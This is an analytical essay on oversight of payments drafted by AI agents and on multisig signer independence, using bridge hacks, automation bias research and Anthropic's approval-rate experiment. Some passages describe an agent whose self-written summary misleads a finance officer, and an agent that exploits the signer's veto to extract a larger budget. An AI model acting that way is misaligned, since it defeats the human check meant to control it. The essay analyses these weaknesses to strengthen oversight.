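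Simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and reports what would change, so the signer doesn't have to interpret the instructions. This can catch mistakes that decoding would miss, such as a trade that returns far less than expected. But the result holds only for the state of the blockchain at that moment. Four Pillars describes scams in which a contract appears harmless during the simulation and acts differently a few seconds later. A simulation that reports only balances would also have missed the danger at Bybit, because replacing the wallet's program doesn't itself move money. To be useful, a simulation has to report changes to owners, permissions and code as well as balances.

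Companies can also reserve a computer solely for signing. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends this, with limited network access and extra monitoring. The firm published the advice on 25 February, before Sygnia's findings. Its first article, *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), had supposed that the attackers compromised the signers' own devices. A reserved computer could well have helped at Radiant, where attackers did compromise the signers' devices. At Bybit, it would have loaded the same false page from Safe's servers unless Bybit had also installed its own copy of the software.

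Trail of Bits also suggests having a contract delay large transfers or restrict where the money can go. Neither measure depends on what signers see on their screens. Bybit's cold wallet mostly needed to send ether to Bybit's own hot wallet, so restricting its destinations would have caused little disruption. But the restriction would also have had to cover changes to the wallet's own program.

### When the agent writes the summary

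An agent can mislead a signer without compromising a website or a computer. Suppose it submits the supplier payment with the note "Pays Northside Supplies $18,400 for office chairs, matches purchase order 2231, new account confirmed". The finance officer reads the note, finds it sensible and approves. But the agent wrote both the payment and the main evidence for it. If a fraudster's email persuaded the agent that the supplier had changed accounts, the agent will repeat that false claim in the note.

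This can happen even when the agent is honest. An agent that misreads an invoice will usually misdescribe it in the same way, so its summary and its draft will agree and both will be wrong. Asking for a longer explanation gives the signer more to read but no independent information.

A summary built from the transaction itself removes part of this problem. Ledger, which markets signing devices for use with agents, explains to developers that under ERC-7730 a wallet takes the amount and recipient from the transaction and the wording from the descriptor. A compatible device then displays the result on its own screen. The agent can still choose a different transaction, but it can't control how the device describes it. If the agent's note gives the amount as $18,400 and the transaction sends $184,000, the device will display $184,000.

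This protection disappears if the agent can edit anything the summary relies on, such as the address book. The agent also shouldn't be the only source of the approval link, since it could send the signer to a page that someone else controls.

Even a perfect translation of the transaction leaves out the reason for it. The data contains an address and an amount but doesn't mention the chairs or the purchase order. As in maker-checker, the finance officer has to look those up in the company's own records. Software can help by adding facts from the wallet's history. A notice that "this wallet has never paid this address" would be more useful to the officer than the agent's assurance that someone confirmed the new account.

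Trades are harder to judge. "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH" means paying at most about $2,381 per WETH, which may be fair one week and terrible the next. If the agent misplaced the decimal point and wrote 0.042, the sentence would be just as clear, but the signer would be agreeing to accept as little as a tenth of that amount. A good approval screen would therefore show the current market price beside the agent's minimum, and take that price from a source the agent can't edit.

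Agents also tend to bundle steps, for example by granting a permission, making a trade and depositing the proceeds in one transaction. This is convenient because the signer approves only once, but it makes the transaction harder to display. *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide on the standard's website, still lists support for batched and multi-action transactions as a future direction. Ordinary payments have the same problem, since a screen that shows "171 payments, $1.4 million" would look identical if the agent had replaced one supplier's account with a thief's.

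A company could accept only proposals that its signers' devices can display in full, and have software reject the rest before they reach the queue. The agent would have to split its bundles into separate transactions and avoid services without descriptors, which would add fees and rule out some trades. But unreadable screens would no longer be routine, so a signer who saw one would know to stop.

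## How signers decide, and why they often approve without checking

The finance officer can approve the agent's payment without thinking even when the screen shows exactly what the payment will do. Boredom and hurry explain part of this, but even an officer with plenty of time would often have a sensible reason to approve a payment unread.

### Knowing less than the proposer

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that all look the same until someone investigates them. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e.

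A superior picks the best project if informed, and otherwise can either approve the subordinate's suggestion or do nothing. Approving is better on average because their interests overlap enough. The subordinate's choice therefore goes ahead with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is. If a signer understands 20% of proposals and the agent understands 90%, the agent's choice prevails 72% of the time, even though the signer could refuse every proposal.

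The model also gives the value of checking. Let B be the superior's gain from the best project, and let α be the share of that gain the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. An informed superior gets B and an uninformed one gets αeB on average, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B. When αe rises from 0.90 to 0.99, checking becomes worth a tenth as much. As an agent gets more reliable, its signer therefore has a good reason to give its proposals less attention.

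The same thing happens with supplier bills. Suppose five payments in 1,000 are bad, a bad payment loses its whole amount, and a three-minute check costs $1.50 of the officer's time and always catches a bad payment. Checking a $300 payment saves $1.50 on average, so it breaks even, and the $18,400 bill is well worth checking. If the agent improves until only five payments in 100,000 are bad, the break-even point rises to $30,000, and the officer should approve the $18,400 bill unread. The calculation assumes bad payments occur at a fixed rate, so it doesn't hold if fraudsters learn the threshold.

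Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who don't look at the annual report until it's finished, when they usually have to accept it. A signer who first sees a trade when the quoted price is about to expire has the same problem.

An uninformed signer can sometimes still block harmful proposals by requiring proof. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which some projects would harm the superior and the subordinate can prove which ones wouldn't. The superior can then refuse anything that comes without proof. Similarly, a finance officer who knows nothing about office chairs can reject every payment that lacks a matching purchase order in the company's own records, but this only works if the agent can't create the purchase order.

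In the model, one reason for superiors to check less is that subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. That reason seems much less important for software, because a company can check an agent's drafts as often as it likes without discouraging the agent.

### Take it or leave it

A signer who fully understands a proposal can still approve something they don't much like. Suppose an agent runs a company's advertising and tries to get the largest budget it can. The finance officer would prefer to spend $50,000 and considers each dollar over that as bad as each dollar under. If the officer refuses the proposal, the company spends nothing this month. Since $0 and $100,000 are equally far from $50,000, the officer will accept any proposal up to $100,000. An agent that can predict this will propose $100,000 and get twice what the officer wanted to spend.

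Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed this model for school budgets and similar votes, in which officials make one proposal and residents can only accept or reject it. The outcome depends heavily on the fallback, meaning what happens after a refusal. In the advertising example, the officer's limit is 100 minus the fallback, as long as the fallback is no more than 50:

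| Spending if the officer refuses | Officer's loss from refusing | Largest proposal the officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if officials can raise some money without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. If the agent may spend 30 on advertising without approval, refusing its proposal no longer means having no advertising, and the agent can get at most 70. The officer gives up control over the first 30 but ends up closer to their ideal amount. So letting an agent spend up to a limit without approval can strengthen the signer's position, at least when refusing would otherwise be painful.

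In the model, the proposer wants as much money as possible, knows exactly what the voters will accept and faces a single vote. An agent that pays fixed supplier bills has little reason to inflate them. The model fits agents that choose how much of something to buy, such as advertising or computing power. An agent with a record of several hundred approvals and refusals could probably estimate its signer's limit quite well.

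A signer who can change the amount to 50 and then approve it doesn't have this problem. The owners of a multisig can't edit a transaction while signing it, so they have to ask for a new draft. That takes time, and an agent that submits its proposals an hour before a deadline leaves them very little.

Repeated proposals can leave signers worse off when they want different things. Suppose three department heads each have a budget of 30 and hold the keys to a 2-of-3 wallet. The proposer first offers the heads 35, 35 and 0 and keeps 20 for its own projects, and the first two approve. It then offers 0, 40 and 5 and keeps 45, and the last two approve. Finally, it offers 5, 0 and 10, and the first and third heads approve, which leaves the proposer with 75 of the original 90.

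These department heads are short-sighted, but looking ahead might not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models voters who look ahead but face a proposer who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. If preferences meet a condition that holds in problems like dividing a budget, the proposer gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. A single signer with a veto is safer if they understand the proposals, because they can refuse any that would leave them worse off.

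### Why people miss rare problems

In economists' models, signers approve bad proposals for good reasons, but real signers also make mistakes. One relevant mistake that psychologists have measured is missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

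The rarest targets can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A checker who regularly catches duplicate invoices might therefore miss a changed bank account if one comes up only once a year.

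Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to wandering attention.

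Payment signers work under similar conditions, but these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to payments because judging an invoice is different from finding a knife in an X-ray image. If an agent drafts five bad payments in 1,000, its signer is looking for something rarer than the rare targets in Wolfe's experiment. Improving the agent makes bad payments rarer, so each remaining one is probably easier to miss.

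### Relying on another check

People also check less carefully when they think something else is already checking. When that something is a machine, psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants who had it missed the event about 41% of the time. Participants without the aid missed the same events about 3% of the time, although both groups had the same gauges.

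The participants also tended to follow the aid when it was wrong and the gauges contradicted it. A finance officer could likewise accept an agent's note that the supplier's new account is "confirmed", even with the old account number on the same screen.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient, which is close to maker-checker. A 2020 review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little good evidence to conclude that two checks work better than one.

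There is some evidence that double checks help. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) compared nurses checking alone with nurses checking in pairs in a simulation. The share who caught a wrong dose rose from 9% alone to 33% in pairs, and the share who noticed a wrong vial rose from 54% to 100%. Still, two-thirds of the double checks missed the wrong dose.

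One reason for the mixed results may be that the second nurse often knows the expected answer. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) is based on observations of nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, the first nurse had nearly always told the second what to expect, and these checks weren't associated with fewer errors than single checks. Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, perhaps because they chose to check when they were paying attention.

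### Sign-off that became routine

In 2010, American courts and newspapers discovered that mortgage companies were "robo-signing" foreclosure documents. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 a month, including sworn statements that he had personal knowledge of the borrowers' debts, though he didn't. Working full time on nothing else, he would have had about a minute for each. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses, in a deal worth about $25 billion.

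Most of the borrowers had probably fallen behind on their payments, so most of the statements may have been broadly true. But a court relies on a sworn statement because the signer would refuse to sign a false one, and an employee who doesn't look at the records can't tell whether a statement is false.

#### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna refused claims. Cigna had a list of tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Under a system called PXDX, software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a company doctor signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at a time.

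Signing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and 15,000 hours at three minutes each. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that Cigna had previously paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Signing in bulk made it cheap to refuse them instead. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled, which gave them no reason to slow down.

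Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it created the system to speed up payments for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". A judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, as their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows.

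The speed alone doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. ProPublica later reported that a member of Congress had written to Cigna citing an overturn rate of about 80% for a different group of its refusals, but PXDX may have been more or less accurate. In 1.2 seconds, the doctors probably added almost nothing to the software's decision. Patients whose unusual symptoms justified an unusual test needed a doctor to open the file.

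#### 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. This created an order worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended size. The software repeatedly asked the trader to confirm the order, which is the same task a signer has. This wasn't a failure of dual control, though, because no second person had to approve the order.

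The trader first checked a field that normally shows the order's value. Because a price feed was down, the field multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A window then opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader overrode the warnings without reading them all. A final window correctly showed that about $196 billion was still to be sold, and the trader clicked "OK".

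Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after entering it. It lost $48 million, and European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

The automatic limits worked much better than the warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. These stopped $248 billion of the order without anyone having to read them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on an order's total value since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have stopped the whole order.

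A separate monitoring team received 284 alerts about the order but didn't raise the alarm. The trader found the mistake by looking at the desk's overall exposure, which showed a large bet against European shares when the trader expected the opposite. Two years later, Citigroup's $81 trillion error was found in a similar way.

Unlike the approvers in the Revlon case, the trader in London had a correct total on the last screen and needed only to read it. After 711 warnings, the trader apparently treated the twelve-digit number as another prompt to click through.

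### How often people approve what agents ask

The best public numbers on how often people approve agents' requests come from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

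That article also describes an experiment that is much more informative than either percentage. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which part of their behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

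Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with a software reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. A supplier payment is usually easier to understand than a computer command, so finance officers would not necessarily do equally badly.

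Many users turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests. The equivalent for payments would be a finance officer raising the agent's spending limit from $1,000 to $50,000 after a month of uneventful approvals.

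### Testing the signer

A 97% approval rate would be right if 3% of the requests were bad, but it can also make a useless signer look strict. Someone who refuses 3% of payments at random catches only 3% of the bad ones, yet seems stricter than a careful signer who approves 99.5%.

A better measure is the share of bad payments that a signer refuses minus the share of good payments they refuse. A perfect signer scores 100 points, while someone who approves everything or refuses at random scores zero. For Claude Code, subtracting the users' overall refusal rate of 3% from the testers' 13.6% suggests a score of roughly 11 points, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

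A company can calculate this from the bad payments it discovers later, but it may never discover the most convincing frauds. Planting false payments avoids this problem because the company knows about every one.

Measuring how often a signer misses bad payments takes many planted ones. A signer who misses 14% of bad payments still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 planted ones in a row, so a perfect score on 20 doesn't rule out that miss rate. Ruling out a 5% miss rate with similar confidence requires the signer to catch about 60 in a row.

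Time per decision is easier to collect. A very short time, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, is good evidence that nobody read the file. A long time is little evidence that someone did, since the signer may have been doing something else. Records of which documents the signer opened are more useful.

A company can also work out in advance whether careful review is possible. If an agent submits 200 proposals a day, spending 30 seconds on each takes 100 minutes. That is manageable, but 30 seconds is only enough to read the screen. Spending three minutes comparing each payment with its documents would take ten hours. An officer who sets aside 20 minutes has six seconds for each payment, which is too little for careful review even if the officer is told to be careful.

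If five in every 1,000 payments were bad, this officer would see about one bad payment a day among 199 good ones. If the officer reviewed all 200 in one sitting and tired as quickly as Anthropic's testers, they would catch 17% of bad payments among the first 50 and 5% after that, or 8% on average. The bad payment would get through on 11 days out of 12.

### What helps

Asking signers for fewer, larger decisions seems promising. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that their answer depends on what the agent proposes, though not that they catch more dangers, because they may be rejecting plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, and plans are easy to revise. For payments, a company could have the officer approve a month's advertising plan instead of 300 separate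 purchases, and have software enforce the plan's limits.

Combining unrelated payments into one batch doesn't help, because the officer still has to check each of them.

Access to source documents makes checking easier, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior checks more when checking is easier. The approval screen could show the purchase order and the supplier's previous account number, taken from the company's own records, beside the payment. It could also hide the agent's conclusion until the officer has looked at the evidence, to avoid the problem hospitals have when the second checker is told what to expect.

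Requiring a reason for each approval has some indirect support. In an experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. But a signer who has to write 200 reasons a day will soon be pasting in a stock phrase such as "matches invoice". It would probably work better to require reasons only for large or unusual payments, and to ask for a fact the signer has to look up, such as the date of the last payment to that account.

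Making people slow down or look at everything has a poor record of keeping them from missing rare targets. Becker and colleagues list several attempts that failed to remove the problem, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. Having two people search produced mixed results.

In one study, the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was there. It returned when they then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. The method would also be impractical at an airport, where screeners would have to pick something suspicious in every bag.

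Payments may suit this method better. An officer could pick the most suspicious payment in each group of 40 and investigate it for three minutes. For 200 payments a day, that would take 15 minutes, plus the time to compare them. The officer could phone the supplier instead of rereading the same screen, which would provide new evidence before the final decision. Nobody seems to have tested this on payments, but a trial would be cheap.

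Planted test items have the best experimental support. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. Adding 50 test images with feedback to 250 real ones improved the students' detection of the real targets, with very few false alarms, whether the test images were grouped together or scattered through the session. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

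Detection improved mostly for targets that resembled the test items. A company that plants only invoices with changed bank accounts shouldn't expect its officers to get better at spotting duplicates. Test items can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested by Wolfe's group, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also led people to report more targets that weren't there. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

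A planted payment also has to be harmless if the signer approves it. Anthropic's researchers did this by changing only the text that the testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran. A payment company shouldn't copy that method, because it would need a tool that shows signers one transaction while they approve another, like the one the thieves used against Bybit. It would be safer to plant real drafts that pay an account the company owns.

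## How independent the signers are

A company that doesn't trust its finance officer to catch every bad payment can add signers. Extra signers help a lot if they make different mistakes at different times, but very little if the same fault can fool or compromise all of them. In 2022, a thief got valid signatures from five of nine signers by breaking into one company.

### The arithmetic of adding signers

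Suppose each of n signers independently approves a bad proposal with probability q. Under an m-of-n rule, the proposal passes if at least m of them approve it, which happens with probability

P = Σ C(n,k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k), summed over k from m to n.

Here k is the number of signers who approve, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k signers from n. In a 2-of-3 wallet with q = 0.1, exactly two signers can approve in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. All three approve with probability 0.001, so P = 3 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.028.

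Now suppose that, with probability c, something makes every signer approve, such as a forged purchase order in records they all rely on. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that the bad proposal passes is then c + (1 − c)P. The table uses invented figures of q = 0.1 and c = 0.05.

| Rule | Bad proposals passed if signers are independent | With a 5% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
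| One signer | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2-of-2 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| 3-of-6 | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 5.0% |

Adding signers cannot bring the last column below 5%. Moving from 2-of-3 to 5-of-7 cuts the share of bad proposals that pass by a factor of about 160 if the signers are independent, but by only about a third with the common cause. Halving c instead would lower the 2-of-3 wallet's share to 5.2%, nearly as low as with 5-of-7, and each payment would still need only two approvals.

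The idea comes from the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for back-up equipment in nuclear power plants and similar facilities. Beta is the share of a component's failures that affect all the components at once. The table shows slightly higher failure rates than that model would, because it adds the shared fault to each signer's own 10%. If each signer failed 10% of the time in total and half of those failures were shared, the 2-of-3 wallet would pass just under 6% of bad proposals.

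The formula also assumes that the signers are equally careful. If three independent signers approve 1%, 10% and 50% of bad proposals, a 2-of-3 wallet passes 5.5% of them. The company would catch more bad payments by relying on the most careful signer alone.

### One break-in, five signatures

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity, built a blockchain called Ronin and a bridge connecting it to Ethereum. A bridge holds users' assets on one blockchain and issues equivalents on another. Releasing assets from the Ronin bridge required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approved withdrawals. On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five validators' signatures to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-backed tokens, worth more than $500 million in total.

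According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators, so an attacker who broke into the company needed only one more. That fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked Axie DAO for help, so Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When the attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems through one employee, they used the old permission to get the fifth signature.

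The bridge required approval from five of its nine validators throughout. If nine unrelated organisations had run them, the attacker would probably have needed five break-ins. With four validators at Sky Mavis, two would have been enough, and the forgotten permission reduced that to one.

Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) names the small number of validators as the root cause. That seems only partly right, because a hundred validators would have been no safer if Sky Mavis had run them all. Ronin immediately raised the threshold from five to eight and planned to add validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100.

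Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five of the nine validators because some validators fell behind the blockchain and couldn't sign. Suppose each validator is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. A 5-of-9 bridge would be unable to approve transfers about 0.09% of the time, and an 8-of-9 bridge about 23% of the time. A high threshold therefore causes frequent outages unless the signers are reliable, which may be why companies settle for low ones.

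Three months later, thieves took about $100 million from Horizon, a bridge run by the blockchain company Harmony. Two of its five keys were enough to approve a transfer. The formula also works for stolen keys if q is the chance that a thief gets any particular key. In the table, 2-of-5 is barely better than a single key, because a thief can use any of ten pairs.

Harmony said it had encrypted each key twice and that no single machine could read more than one of them, according to Security Affairs. But Harmony stored the keys itself, and the attacker decrypted several. After the theft, Harmony raised its requirement to four of the five keys, according to Halborn. It isn't clear that this would have stopped the theft, because Harmony didn't say how many keys the attacker had decrypted.

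### One person's cloud account

Multichain, another bridge, used a shared key whose pieces were supposed to be stored on separate servers. The claimant in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (High Court of Singapore, 2024) said that Multichain's user agreement described these servers as "incapable of one-person control".

Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, in May 2023. His colleagues then found they had lost access to the servers. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team's explanation that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account, which nobody else could log in to. The security firm BlockSec told DL News that Zhaojun alone managed all the keys.

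On 7 July, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the team couldn't log in to the servers to intervene, and that a week later it announced it was shutting down. Putting everything under one account let one login reach the whole key and kept everyone else from protecting the money.

The Singapore court awarded the Fantom Foundation, which had assets on the bridge, about $2.19 million. Multichain didn't defend the case, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's version of the facts and made no finding on whether it was accurate.

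Some wallets deliberately let one person hold several keys. According to *SoK: Cryptocurrency Wallets* (2024), a Bitpay wallet user can keep every key of a multisig on their own machines. This setup, like the consumer wallets that split one customer's key, protects against a lost laptop but not against the user's own bad decisions.

A wallet can run on multisig software and still need only one signature. With a threshold of one, each extra owner makes the wallet less safe, because any owner can pay alone. If three independent owners each approve a bad proposal with probability q = 0.1, it passes 27% of the time. Anyone who relies on a wallet described as a multisig needs to know its threshold as well as its owners.

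### What signers have in common

Most companies won't leave all their keys in one cloud account, but colleagues in an ordinary office share plenty of other things.

Signers who use the same model of hardware device are less independent, because a flaw in that model affects all of them. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for moving assets between blockchains, recommends giving its signing committee secure hardware from different makers, such as Intel, AMD and Amazon. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a flaw that a thief can exploit. Three signers with the same model have a 5% chance of being fooled together. With three different models, the chance that at least two have a flaw is about 0.7%, assuming the makers don't share components.

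The same reasoning applies to software. Bybit's three executives all relied on the same false page, and a signer using a different program might have seen something else.

People who work for one employer usually share a network and an IT department, so an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may reach all their computers. They may also share a manager. If the finance officer and an assistant report to the same director, an urgent request that seems to come from the director could persuade them both, and an assistant who has doubts may not want to hold up the payment.

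When an agent drafts the payment, all the signers also read the same note, including any mistakes in it. (Programs that review payments can have this problem too, for example when they run on the same AI model.)

To stop a single fault from approving a bad payment, an m-of-n wallet should have fewer than m signers who depend on any one device model, website, employer or manager. In a 2-of-3 wallet, no two signers can share any of these. In a 3-of-5 wallet, two signers can use the same device model, so the wallet needs at least three models. Ronin met this condition for employers while Sky Mavis ran four validators under a threshold of five, but Axie DAO's permission to sign on its behalf gave Sky Mavis the fifth signature.

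A fault can also block legitimate payments, for example when an update stops every device of one model from signing. To prevent that, no more than n − m signers should have any one thing in common. A 5-of-7 wallet needs only two device models, split four and three, to prevent theft through a flaw in one model, but it needs at least four to keep making payments if any one model stops working.

#### When a colleague has already signed

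Signers can also influence each other. If the second signer approves whatever the first has approved, a 2-of-2 wallet with q = 0.1 passes 10% of bad proposals instead of 1%. The hospital nurses who told their colleagues what dose to expect had a similar problem.

The second signer may have a good reason to skip the check. In the earlier example, with five bad payments in 1,000, checking was worthwhile for any payment above $300. If the first signer catches nine out of ten bad payments, only about five in 10,000 of the payments that reach the second signer are bad, so checking is worthwhile only above about $3,000.

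But the first signer can reason the same way about the second. If each assumes that the other will catch nine bad payments out of ten, both will approve a $2,000 bill unread, although either would have checked it as the only signer. For bills between $300 and $3,000, adding a signer could therefore make the company less safe. They might not discover their mistake for months, since nearly all the bills are fine.

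A company could make signers more independent by hiding earlier approvals until each signer has decided. It could also give the signers different jobs, with one comparing the bill with the purchase order and the other phoning the supplier about the account. Neither signer could then assume that the other had already done their check, and the two would use separate evidence.

Hiding the first approval can deprive later signers of useful information. *Multisig SOP*, a set of procedures published on an Ethereum notes site, tells later signers to make sure that the first signer acted willingly. An unusual transaction might mean that somebody was threatening the first signer. *Multisig SOP* also requires the coordinator to confirm through a trusted channel that the transaction is expected, which would let signers learn about a problem without seeing who had approved.

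### What is known about real wallets

Blockchains are public, so researchers can count the keys and thresholds of many multisig wallets. *Wallet Contracts on Ethereum* (2020) found 239,839 copies of one design, BitGo's 2-of-3 wallet. Of these, 217,152 were a single version created by only 516 accounts, an average of about 420 each. Two-of-three is built into the design, so most of these wallets probably have that threshold because a few hundred customers chose BitGo's product. The count is therefore weaker evidence that people prefer two-of-three than its size suggests.

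Larger sums may require somewhat more signatures. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) gives the example of dYdX, a trading network controlled by a 3-of-5 multisig, and warns that three rogue signers were enough to hijack the whole network.

*BlockSci* (2017) found that multisig addresses held about 13% of all bitcoins in August 2017. It also showed that outsiders can spot changes to these wallets. A transfer from one 2-of-3 address to another may reveal that an employee has left or lost a device, and a thief can use this to time a theft for when the signers are disorganised.

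These counts don't show whether the keys belong to different people, or whether those people share an employer. There seems to be no published study of how often signers overlap across deployed wallets. The closest is *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025), which looks for groups with influence over several financial projects. But it studies holders of voting tokens, who may not hold a key to any project's wallet.

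Published lists of signers help a little. *Improved Multisig Process and Transparency*, a forum post addressed to Lido, a service that pools people's ether, praises Lido for naming many of its signers but points out that a list of names doesn't prove that each is a different person. The post recommends a checking process run by DeFiSafety, which can confirm that the signers are different people while keeping them anonymous.

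The post also says that a small group often signs almost everything. The formula gives a lower risk of error in this case. If the same three people handle every proposal in a 3-of-6 wallet, all three have to make a mistake for a bad one to pass, which happens 0.1% of the time instead of 1.6%. But the formula leaves out the other three keys, which still work and whose owners are out of practice. A thief could steal those keys or bring a false emergency to the people least used to judging one. The post suggests regular tests, partly to find out whether inactive signers are still around.

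### Choosing the signers

The most detailed public guidance comes from the Security Alliance, a group that publishes free security advice for cryptocurrency projects. The multisig checklist in its *SEAL Frameworks* covers whether an organisation's signers have different roles, live in different places and include outsiders, to a degree that suits the wallet's importance. The group's *SFC*, a later copy of the checklist, also calls for a named person or team responsible for adding and removing signers. Someone with that job at Sky Mavis might have noticed the old permission from Axie DAO.

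The Security Alliance advises against n-of-n wallets, which require every owner to sign, because losing one key would lock the money forever. If each owner has a 5% chance of losing their key, a 3-of-3 wallet has a 14% chance of being locked, compared with 0.7% for a 2-of-3 wallet. The Alliance accepts lower thresholds for wallets that sign often but can do little harm, such as one that can only adjust an interest rate within tight bounds. By the same logic, a company could require two signers for an agent's payments to its forty regular suppliers and four for adding a new supplier.

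Security Alliance guidance also tells people who sign for several wallets to use a different key for each. Otherwise, it isn't clear which wallet a signing request is for. Separate keys also prevent a thief who steals one from voting in the other wallets, although someone who fools or threatens the signer might still get those votes.

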